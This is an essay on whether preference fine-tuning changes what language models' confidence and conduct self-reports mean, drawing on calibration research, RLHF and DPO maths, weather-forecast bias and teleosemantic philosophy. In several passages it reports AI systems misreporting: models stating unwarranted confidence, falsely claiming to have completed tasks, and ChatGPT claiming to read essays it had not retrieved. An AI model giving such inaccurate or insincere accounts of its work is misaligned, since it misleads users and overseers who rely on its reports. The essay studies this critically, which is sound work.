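# Does preference fine-tuning change what a model's self-reports mean?

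## Self-reports and the training that shapes them

A self-report is a statement by a language model about its own knowledge, confidence, internal states or conduct. Chatbots often make such statements ("I'm confident", "I don't know", "I checked the file"), and people rely on them when deciding whether to accept an answer or check further. The models behind chatbots first learn to predict text that people wrote. Developers then train them on people's preferences between answers, which rewards some self-reports over others. On some philosophical theories, the meaning of a signal depends on the selection that produced it. If those theories apply to chatbots, this preference training may change what self-reports mean as well as how often they appear.

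Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, give an example from a medical exam. The question described a 50-year-old man with stomach pain, weight loss and swollen feet, whose stomach lining had enlarged folds and wasted acid-producing cells, and offered four possible causes. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered that it was "fairly confident" the man had pernicious anaemia, "most likely" from an autoimmune attack on those cells. That answer was not among the four choices, and the right one was an overgrowth of the cells that make mucus. When the researchers drew five other samples without asking for expressions of uncertainty, the model gave one wrong cause three times, the autoimmune cause once, and the right choice once, with an explanation that belonged to a different disease.

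People who rate such phrases put "fairly confident" at about a 76% chance of being right and plain "confident" at about 90%, according to a table that Duan and colleagues compiled from psychology studies. A user who took "fairly confident" that way would have trusted an answer that the model seldom repeated. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt had told the model to use uncertainty phrases in its answer and had supplied a list of them. Also, a 76% chance of being right means being wrong about one time in four, so a single error cannot refute the claim.

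The mismatch is easier to see over many answers. The same researchers fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of science exam questions, "I'm confident" got 0.645 and "very likely" got 0.355, whereas people put "very likely" at 0.853. The fit is rough (the word "because" also got 0.355), and other methods give other numbers. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. The fit for GPT-4o gives "likely" a value of zero, which is hard to take at face value.

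When a model misleadingly says it is "fairly confident", the phrase could simply be inaccurate, which is a failure of truthfulness (saying what is true). It could also be insincere, which is a failure of honesty (saying what one believes to be true), if something in the model tracks its doubt and the output conceals it. Or the phrase could mean something different in the model's output from what it means between people, in which case the user has misread it. These explanations call for different remedies, but a wrong answer given confidently is consistent with all of them.

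### Kinds of self-report

Self-reports differ in what would make them correct and in how they can be checked. *Don't Ask* (2026) observes that most research on what models know about themselves concerns factual self-knowledge. Much of that work uses reports of confidence, which a model may give in words or as a number; both count as verbal confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, for instance, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) let a model answer a question and then ask it to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 99. Checking such reports takes many cases, because a confidence of 80% is neither right nor wrong about a single answer.

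Models usually give reports of ignorance, such as "I don't know", in place of an answer. A researcher can test these reports by pressing the model to answer anyway and checking whether the answer is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that has only learned to continue text does not decline to continue by default, so training also has to teach it to report ignorance.

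Reports of internal states are much harder to check. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) collected ratings of how "aversive" a task was from four commercial models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and treated the ratings only as outputs, without claiming that they reflected feelings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for this caution: a chatbot in effect plays a character, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious or one that denies it. The reports do change with context, though, as anxiety-inducing prompts raise models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts then partly lower them.

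Reports of conduct ("I ran the tests") are the easiest to check, because a log often records what the model did. Developers already track them. In its alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

### How training proceeds

Training starts with predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives the example of "statistical relationship" splitting into "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm adjusts the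 model's weights to make that token likelier, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The result is called a base model. Nothing in this procedure penalises the most probable continuation of a sentence for being false.

A base model therefore writes "I'm confident" where a person in its training text would probably have written it. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) interprets an earlier experiment the same way. Researchers put phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" into prompts and found that accuracy varied by more than 80%. Expressions of high certainty lowered accuracy, and the models' confidence scores seemed to copy the language of the training text. Still, if people tend to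 be right when they write "I'm sure", a model that copies them well enough could preserve some of that link between the phrase and accuracy.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers use the same loss to train the model on example answers, which people often write for the purpose. The model now answers questions instead of continuing any text, and the "I" in its output stands for an assistant. Confidence phrases in the examples still reflect what their writers knew, which may be more or less than the model knows.

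Preference fine-tuning makes preferred answers likelier than rejected ones. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lays out the steps. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict the raters' choices. It usually begins as a copy of the SFT model, with the output layer replaced so that it produces a single number. For one pair of answers the loss is

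loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, σ of the score gap is the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 points in favour of the preferred answer cuts the loss to 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 2.13. The formula has no term for truth. A reward model learns to favour correct answers only so far as the raters did, and if they also liked an assured tone, it learns that too. The raters need not be people: *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the labels may come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

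The SFT model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high scores, minus a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model. Because of the KL penalty, training favors a change in the model's habits only where the gain in score outweighs the penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats β, the penalty's weight, as the control on this drift. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from its starting point to raise its score.

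At the exact optimum, the odds between two answers equal their starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap/β). Suppose two answers differ only in the self-report they open with, "I think" or "I'm confident", and the starting model writes the "I think" version four times as often. If the reward model scores the confident version half a point higher and β is 0.25, the odds shift towards it by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share of the two rises from 20% to about 65%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

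Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter route. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by turning the solution above around. If the best model under a given reward has a known form, then one can write the reward in terms of that model: it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the difference between two scores for the same prompt, that last term cancels. Putting the expression into the pairwise loss gives

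loss = −log σ( β · [ log(new/start) for the preferred answer − log(new/start) for the rejected answer ] )

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs, without using a separate reward model or scoring new answers. The preferences still shape the model's behaviour, as in RLHF, so if they favour confident phrasing, the model can learn it this way too.

A further stage applies reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics with known solutions or code that must pass tests. A program supplies the reward, typically for the final result. OpenAI says it trained its o-series, an earlier line of reasoning models, with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. If the program checks only the result, phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I verified this" don't directly affect the reward.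 They can still become more or less common, depending on how often they happen to accompany successful working.

Developers of commercial models say little about how they combine these stages. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained and then given "substantial post-training" towards the values in the company's constitution for its models, but not how much of that post-training was preference fine-tuning. Attributing a phrase to one stage therefore requires checkpoints from before and after that stage, which exist mostly for open models.

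### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap across a whole test. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If the same model gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 55 right, that bin's gap would be 5 points and the ECE over all 200 answers would be 12.5 points.

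Discrimination is how well confidence reports separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scale they use. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance. A system can have perfect calibration without any discrimination. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system which guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always states 50% has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), though its reports don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. A system can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Suppose a model states 99% for its 70 right answers and 95% for its 30 wrong ones. A user who knew what the two figures meant could identify every error, but the model's ECE, with a bin for each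 figure, is 29 points, worse than if it had stated 90% throughout.

This difference matters for what self-reports mean, because poor calibration with good discrimination might be a shift in scale that a translation table could correct, but no table can help if the reports no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Models show some of each problem. When Duan and colleagues scored phrases by their human values, AUROC was clearly above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but below chance for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear distinction between the confidence that models gave to right and wrong answers. It also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from the user. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to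 Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models struggle to match different phrases to distinct levels of internal confidence, although the ranking of the phrases is somewhat consistent across tasks.

There is a general reason to suspect that fine-tuning distorts a model's probabilities. If a sentence continues one way 70% of the time and another way 30%, a model trained on next-token prediction does best by assigning exactly those probabilities. Tian and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning instead encourages the model to put its probability on the most preferred answer. This argument covers only the model's internal probabilities, and fine-tuning may affect statements such as "I'm confident" differently.

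### The argument for a change of meaning

The case that preference fine-tuning changes what self-reports mean has three premises.

1. What an utterance means depends partly on what its production was selected for.
2. Preference fine-tuning is selection of that kind.
3. Preference fine-tuning selects self-reports on a different condition from the one that shaped their human use.

So preference fine-tuning changes what self-reports mean.

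Premise 1 comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories in which content depends on functions acquired through selection or learning. The word "partly" allows for other influences, such as the conventions of the language.

In Premise 2, the raters' choices are the selecting force. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, but notes that natural mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to reduce loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* adds that training feedback determines what counts as success for a model. For a base model, success is a probable continuation, but after RLHF it can be an appropriate answer, including one that fits the facts.

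Premise 3 is the one specific to self-reports. Among people, "I'm confident" presumably stays in use because those who say it are right often enough for listeners to rely on it, and speakers who misuse it lose credibility. Preference fine-tuning makes a model use the phrase more often if raters prefer answers that contain it, and raters often cannot tell whether an answer is right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found reward models that favoured high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. Training could also shape reports of internal states. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) warns that developers could reward statements that match the developers' own beliefs about AI consciousness, and that training a romantic chatbot to appeal to its users could reward claims of emotion.

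Some philosophers who would accept the first two premises have a more favourable view of what raters select. *Can structural correspondences* holds that raters who look for "helpful, honest, and harmless" answers select against false ones because they are false. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, similarly argue that RLHF can give a model's outputs the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. If raters exert the same pressure on self-reports, favouring "I'm confident" where the answer warrants it, then premise 3 fails and the phrase could keep its human meaning. If they mostly reward the tone, DeepSeek's "fairly confident" may have been a different kind of signal than its reader assumed.

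## Four things "meaning" can be, and what would count as a change

Whether preference fine-tuning changes what a model's self-reports mean depends on which sense of "mean" is used. When a chatbot adds "I'm confident" to an answer, the meaning could be what the sentence means in English, what the speaker intends by it, what a listener can infer from it, or what it represents because of the purpose it serves. In ordinary conversation these four usually agree, so people rarely need to separate them. But they can differ, and training doesn't affect them all in the same way.

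### Four senses of the word

A language community sets the conventional meaning of a sentence, and that meaning can change over time. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives "awful" and "bully" as examples of words whose meanings have shifted. But fine-tuning one model doesn't change English. If the model starts adding "I'm confident" to its guesses, the sentence keeps its meaning but is false more often. The convention would change only if large numbers of people picked up the new use from chatbots.

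English leaves some room here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that "quite tall" has no fixed height, since a boy of 130 cm is quite tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. "Confident" has no fixed threshold either. The figure of about 90% in Duan and colleagues' table reflects how people read the word, not a rule of English. A model that says "I'm confident" when it is right 80% of the time is probably using the word within its ordinary range, but it would be hard to say the same of a model that is right 30% of the time.

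Speaker's meaning is what someone intends to get across. According to the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 account, a speaker intends to affect a listener's state of mind, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. Speaker's meaning and conventional meaning can differ when communication goes wrong. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" for a school-age child but sends the text to a nurse, who then tests a patient. The doctor meant something else, but the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Training can alter speaker's meaning only in a system that has intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether language models do.

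The information an utterance carries is what an observer can infer from it, given how the speaker tends to use it. For a confidence phrase, one measure is the share of answers containing the phrase that are right. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and says "I'm confident" with 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An answer with the phrase is then right about 90% of the time. If fine-tuning raises those two rates to 95% and 80%, that share falls to about 73%. Almost any change in how a model uses a phrase will have some effect on the information the phrase carries.

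However, information by itself is a poor candidate for meaning. Suppose the same model, before fine-tuning, is given harder questions and gets only 40% right. If it still uses the phrase with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an answer with the phrase is again right about 73% of the time. Nobody would conclude that the harder questions had changed the meaning of "confident". And if the phrase meant only "this answer has a 73% chance of being right", the model could never be overconfident, because the phrase would mean whatever the success rate turned out to be.

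Functional content, the kind of meaning that premise 1 of the argument concerns, allows a self-report to be wrong. The function of "I'm confident" could be to mark answers that a listener can rely on, even if some of the answers it marks are wrong. If the argument's premises hold, preference fine-tuning could change this content without changing the English sentence's conventional meaning.

### Whether model outputs mean anything

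Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's "I'm confident" has no meaning to change. They argue that literal meaning requires intentions and that language models lack the right ones. They begin their case for the requirement with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and thinks she is talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

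They then extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give meanings to the same strings, so something has to tie an utterance to the conventions of English in particular. They argue that beliefs and intentions do this in people, though these are often implicit and the speaker may be unable to put them into words.

They deny such intentions to models because of how models work. A tokenizer gives the string "bat" the same number whatever it refers to, and the model learns only to predict further tokens. They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same statistical patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs, so the meanings seem not to affect it. On this view, users pretend that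 a competent speaker produced the text and thereby give it an "ersatz meaning", which can still lead them to true beliefs.

The point about token numbers is weaker than it looks. "Bat" starts from the same vector in every sentence, but a transformer, the type of network behind these models, then adjusts that vector to the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models separate fine-grained word senses in this way. The thought experiment still works despite this objection, because a model could separate the two uses of "bat" by their neighbouring words in either language.

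The best reply to the intention requirement comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". Stone and Stojnić point out that the sentence is false, and that the speaker would lose the point in a trivia contest, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". According to psychological models of speech, an intended concept activates several related words, and the speaker says the most active one even if it is wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a slip gets its meaning from the speaker's general intention to speak English, and that a language model lacks this intention too. That would defend a weaker requirement, which no longer demands a specific intention for each word.

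Stone and Stojnić conclude that a word has its standing meaning as long as the process that produced it selected an item whose history runs back through other speakers to the word's coining. Models learn words with such histories from text and select among them when they write, unlike a wave that happens to carve letters in sand. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

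They also argue that critics of chatbots need this conclusion. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent as links. It replied, "I am actually reading them—every word", though it had not retrieved them. To call that self-report false, critics have to grant that the sentence had a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that it was false on the interpretation any reader would naturally give it, which is all the criticism requires.

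Stone and Stojnić set aside the separate question of what the chatbot itself means. Their account can therefore settle whether "I'm confident" is true but not whether the model was sincere. They do give reasons to doubt that models have communicative intentions. A reward model scores particular texts, and it might give higher scores to texts with a word such as "yes", whatever claim follows it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold, by contrast, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. If they are right, training could change what a chatbot intends by its words. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not say what such intentions would consist in.

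On Stone and Stojnić's view, a word can hardly change its meaning. Stojnić holds that when a word's meaning seems to change, speakers have tacitly coined a new word with the same form. Fine-tuning could then at most help to introduce a second "confident". The two would be separate words, like "racket" the noise and "racket" the sports equipment. Whether to call this a new word or a new meaning is partly a matter of how to count words. A user who mistakes one "confident" for the other is misled in the same way as one who misses a change of meaning.

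Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also argues that model outputs are meaningful, but separates theories of how thoughts get their content from theories of how words do. Using words meaningfully demands less than having thoughts with content, because words belong to a language that already exists. Grindrod applies two theories of word meaning. In the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory, the producers of a naming practice deal with the named thing directly, while consumers rely on the information that producers pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and models are consumers of every name they use. In Ruth Millikan's theory, people keep reproducing a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its function, whatever a speaker has in mind on a given occasion. Models learn from a record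 of such uses, so Grindrod suggests that their words can belong to the same history.

Self-reports fit this picture less well than talk about Aristotle does. People who knew Aristotle passed on what they knew about him, but no human author passed on anything about how sure a particular model is of a particular answer. Human usage can give the word "confident" its meaning, but the history of that usage can't settle whether the model has any access to its own confidence.

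Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning could make outputs meaningful, since models such as GPT-3 already wrote impressively without it and it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference. This is a fair objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that RLHF can supply what meaning requires, but it is weaker against the claim that fine-tuning changes the meaning of a few phrases. Even if fine-tuning is too slight to create meaning across a whole language, it might still change the function of expressions that it rewards directly.

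### "20%" and "excellent"

People have distorted their own signals to suit an audience, and one case has good data. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the channel's forecasts for 42 places with the rain that fell there between November 2004 and January 2006. The channel forecast a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and rain followed 5.5% of the time, or about 270 times instead of the expected 990. This overstatement of small chances is usually called "wet bias". Users could, however, rely on same-day forecasts between 40% and 90%.

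The usual explanation is that audiences prefer it. Curry (2012), in *the weatherman is not a moron*, quotes an article in which the statistician Nate Silver writes that people don't mind when predicted rain fails to arrive but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. The economics website Econlib quotes a passage from Silver's book in which he calls the bias deliberate and Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel says that with zero bias "we'd probably be in trouble".

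Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest a different cause. Forecasters set the percentages indirectly, by changing a description such as "partly cloudy". Software then adjusted the figures to fit, apparently treating all chances below about 30% as nearly the same. Both causes may have operated, but only the first involves insincerity. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% and publishes 20% to please viewers is insincere. If the software turns the forecaster's 5% into 20%, the forecast is just as inaccurate, but nobody has been insincere. The published figures and the rainfall records would look the same in both cases.

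The figure "20%" seems to have kept its meaning. The same forecasters used higher figures in the standard way, and Rose's talk of bias makes sense only if 20% still meant one chance in five. The audience had not adjusted for the bias. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, think that users probably take forecasts at face value and that few would know how to correct them. But the information had changed, since anyone with the earlier results could read a same-day "20%" as about 5%.

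The gap was much smaller in later data. Regional tables based on Bickel, Floehr and Kim's forecasts from 2008 to 2010 show rain after 17% of "20%" forecasts in *TWC Southeast* and after 16% in *TWC West*. These tables leave out same-day forecasts, so the comparison with 5.5% is rough.

Bickel and colleagues analysed almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, and some of the faults they found go beyond a shift of scale. When The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after its next-day forecasts of 80%. It also deliberately avoided forecasting 50%, because it believed users would take that figure as a sign of ignorance. CustomWeather's forecasts from seven days ahead were far worse, with much the same spread of figures whether or not rain followed. A table of past results can correct the misordering in The Weather Channel's figures,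 but it cannot supply information that CustomWeather's long-range forecasts lacked.

Letters of reference are a better candidate for a change of meaning. People often complain that referees call nearly everyone "excellent". Suppose that 10 students in a class of 100 are outstanding, and that referees at first use the word only for them. If referees then extend it to the best 50, a student with an "excellent" letter has a one in five chance of being outstanding. The absence of the word becomes more informative, because a student whose referee writes only "good" is now in the bottom half of the class. If referees use the word for all 100 students, readers learn nothing from it about any of them.

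Whether those referees misuse "excellent" depends on what their readers know. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that speakers cannot mean something if they have no reason to think their audience could work it out. For example, someone talking to Canadians cannot say "There is something in the boot" and mean the trunk of a car. By the same reasoning, a referee writing to a reader who knows the custom can use "excellent" to mean "in the better half" without deceiving anyone. The same letter would mislead a reader in a country without the custom. If everyone involved came to treat "excellent" as the correct word for a middling student, the word would have gained a second conventional meaning, at least in letters. People who complain of inflation still hold referees to the older standard, which suggests that this hasn't fully happened.

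Chatbots seem closer to the forecasters than to the referees. Most users have no record of how often a particular model is right when it says "I'm confident", and a new version may use the phrase differently. For a custom like the referees' to exist, people on both sides have to know about it, and it has to stay stable long enough for them to learn it.

### Telling the changes apart

A hypothetical model's answers fall into two equal-sized groups, one right 90% of the time and the other 65%. Its confidence phrases could change in either of the ways shown here while its answers stay the same.

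| | Answers right 90% of the time | Answers right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | "I'm confident" | "I think" |
| After a shift of scale | "I'm certain" | "I'm confident" |
| After a loss of discrimination | "I'm confident" | "I'm confident" |

Both changes look like a loss of accuracy to a user who reads the phrases in the ordinary way, because "I'm confident" now accompanies answers that don't warrant it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare success rates across all the phrases the model uses. The two groups still have different phrases with different success rates after a shift of scale, whereas a loss of discrimination leaves only "I'm confident", with a rate of 77.5%.

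To show a loss of sincerity, a researcher needs evidence that something in the model still separates the two groups while its words do not, and success rates cannot provide that. For example, the model might say "I'm confident" about all of its answers but still go back and check the weaker ones whenever it has a search tool.

To show that the phrase has changed meaning, a researcher needs evidence about the standard for using it correctly. Suppose the scale has shifted and the model now says "I'm confident" about answers that are right 65% of the time. A researcher could ask it how likely such an answer is to be right. If it says 90%, it seems to be using the phrase in the ordinary way and overestimating its accuracy. If it says 65%, reads a user's "I'm confident" as 65% too, and is corrected by that standard by its users and developers, then the phrase works as it might in a dialect. Stone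 and Stojnić would presumably count this as a new word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still deny that the output means anything, but they advise users to choose the interpretation likely to give them the most knowledge, which here would be 65%.

Functional content depends on why training favoured the phrase, so even this pattern of use would not be enough to identify it. Two models could use the phrase identically, one because raters rewarded it where the answer warranted it and the other because raters liked its tone. A theory that ties content to selection could still assign the phrase a different content in each model. Testing for a change in functional content therefore requires evidence about the training, such as the raters' choices and the reward model's scores, as well as the finished model's answers.

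## Meaning from selection: teleosemantics

Premise 1, that a model's training history can help determine what "I'm confident" represents, rests on teleosemantics. Philosophers developed teleosemantic theories in the 1980s to explain how a physical state can represent something else and, in particular, how it can misrepresent it.

### Functions and mistakes

On a simpler theory, a signal represents whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. Vervet monkeys give separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, but Birch mentions in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that they sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. If the call means whatever causes it, it means "leopard or cheetah", and a monkey that gives it on seeing a cheetah is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because each apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content.

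Teleosemantics avoids the problem by separating what a thing does from what it is for. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) roughly defines a thing as having the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did F. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping by ancestral hearts helped spread the genes that build hearts. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it didn't help spread those genes.

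A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, borrows Millikan's example of a chameleon that sits on a branch and turns a shade of brown it may never have shown before. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, because natural selection favoured the mechanism that produces it for matching backgrounds. Teleosemantics needs functions of this kind to explain the meaning of language, since many sentences are new.

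On this definition, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. A can opener that won't open cans is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a representation can occur when the condition it has the function of marking is absent, and then it is false.

Failures can even outnumber successes. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most "eagle" calls. Looking up at a cloud does a monkey very little harm, but ignoring an eagle may be fatal, so selection could favour monkeys that call at the slightest sign of an eagle. The call would still mean "eagle", because all the benefit that kept it in use came from times when there was an eagle. So a low success rate for "I'm confident" doesn't by itself show that the phrase has changed its meaning.

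### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. These things are often flies, which the frog eats. Teleosemantic theorists agree that the signal from the frog's eye to its tongue gets its content from selection, but they disagree about what that content is.

Millikan looks at a signal's consumer, the system that uses it, rather than the producer that sends it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail and others dive for cover, the divers are the consumers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes her method as identifying what the consumer is for, finding the past occasions when doing that job helped its kind survive, and asking what the signal had to correspond to on those occasions. The frog's tongue system is for getting food, and it got food when the signal coincided with food. So the signal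 means "frog food here, now", and a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake.

Karen Neander bases a representation's meaning on the system that produces it. In her theory, a sensory state represents whatever selection shaped the sensory system to respond to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that ancestral frogs lacked. The signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at dirt has seen correctly but was unlucky. The signal can still be mistaken, as when frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

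The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that selection cannot settle what its signal means. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings, all flies are small, dark, moving things and nothing else is. A mechanism that helps the frog catch flies then also helps it catch small, dark, moving things, so both descriptions of its function fit the history of selection. It is also unclear whether the function is to catch the fly, get it to the stomach or obtain nutrients, since the frog benefits only if all three happen. Papineau replies that each part of an animal has its own function, which is the most immediate effect that selection favoured it for. If a frog catches a fly but cannot swallow it, the prey-catching system is not at fault. He concludes that the signal means "flying insect", though he had earlier argued that its content was indeterminate.

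This dispute does not affect premise 1, because selection fixes the content on all three theories, but it does matter for self-reports. Suppose a model has learned to say "I'm confident" when a question is of a familiar kind, because answers to familiar questions are usually right. By Millikan's method, the phrase means that the answer is right, since that is what users need from it. By Neander's method, it would mean that the question is familiar, so the report would be true even if the answer to a familiar question were wrong. However, Neander did not intend her theory for such cases. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, describes the book's aim as explaining only the nonconceptual content of perception.

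Millikan's method has a well-known counterintuitive result. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them notice and enjoy red. They climb hills at dawn to look for it, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. Millikan accepts that the kimu's inner state means "fewer snorf this way", though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would approach a red flag even if snorf surrounded it. Papineau finds this reasonable as long as the state only sends kimu uphill. If it also helped them find apples and avoid blood, it might well mean "red", because the content would have to serve all those purposes.

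People use "I'm confident" for many purposes, such as deciding whether to act on an answer, look it up or ask somebody else. Knowing whether the answer is likely to be right helps with all of these, so by Papineau's reasoning, the phrase means in ordinary human use that the answer is likely to be right.

### Learning as selection

Genes don't produce the habit of saying "I'm confident", so premise 1 is useful here only if processes faster than evolution can supply functions. Most teleosemantic theorists accept this. Papineau holds that learning keeps some responses and drops others because of their effects, and that the responses it keeps have the function of producing those effects. Justin Garson argues that selection need not involve copying, and that a process only has to retain some items and not others.

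Nicholas Shea built learning into his theory from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a system as representing when three conditions hold together:

- The system produces some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. (Deliberate design can also do the job.)
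- Parts inside the system correlate with relevant features of the world, or mirror the relations between them.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, while one that also responds to light just meets it. Shea calls the resulting functions task functions. In a reply to critics, he argues that they pick out which of a system's outputs count as successes. His theory needs a standard for success because it uses correct representation to explain success.

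Tyler Burge objects that theories like these find representations in plants and bacteria, where positing representations explains nothing. Wu (2026) objects in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics assumes a system already organised to use its states as representations, and so cannot explain how the first representations arose. Both objections are more serious for states inside a model than for its utterances, because the consumers of an utterance like "I'm confident" are people, who relied on each other's words long before chatbots existed.

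### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, a freak accident in a swamp produces a molecule-for-molecule replica of a living person. The replica, Swampman, talks just as the original does, and friends notice no difference. But his states have no history of selection, so according to standard teleosemantics, they have no content. On this view, when he says "I'm confident", he has no belief about anything. Many people find this very hard to accept.

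Millikan accepts it. She compares an accidental double of this kind to fool's gold, since people who know the word "gold" perfectly well can still mistake something else for gold. She presents her definition as a discovery about what functions are, like the discovery that water is H2O, so she does not count everyday reactions to imaginary cases as evidence against it. She adds that in the real world, anything so well organised has the right kind of history. The way it works now is therefore a reliable sign that it has a function, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid, but the function does not consist in working that way.

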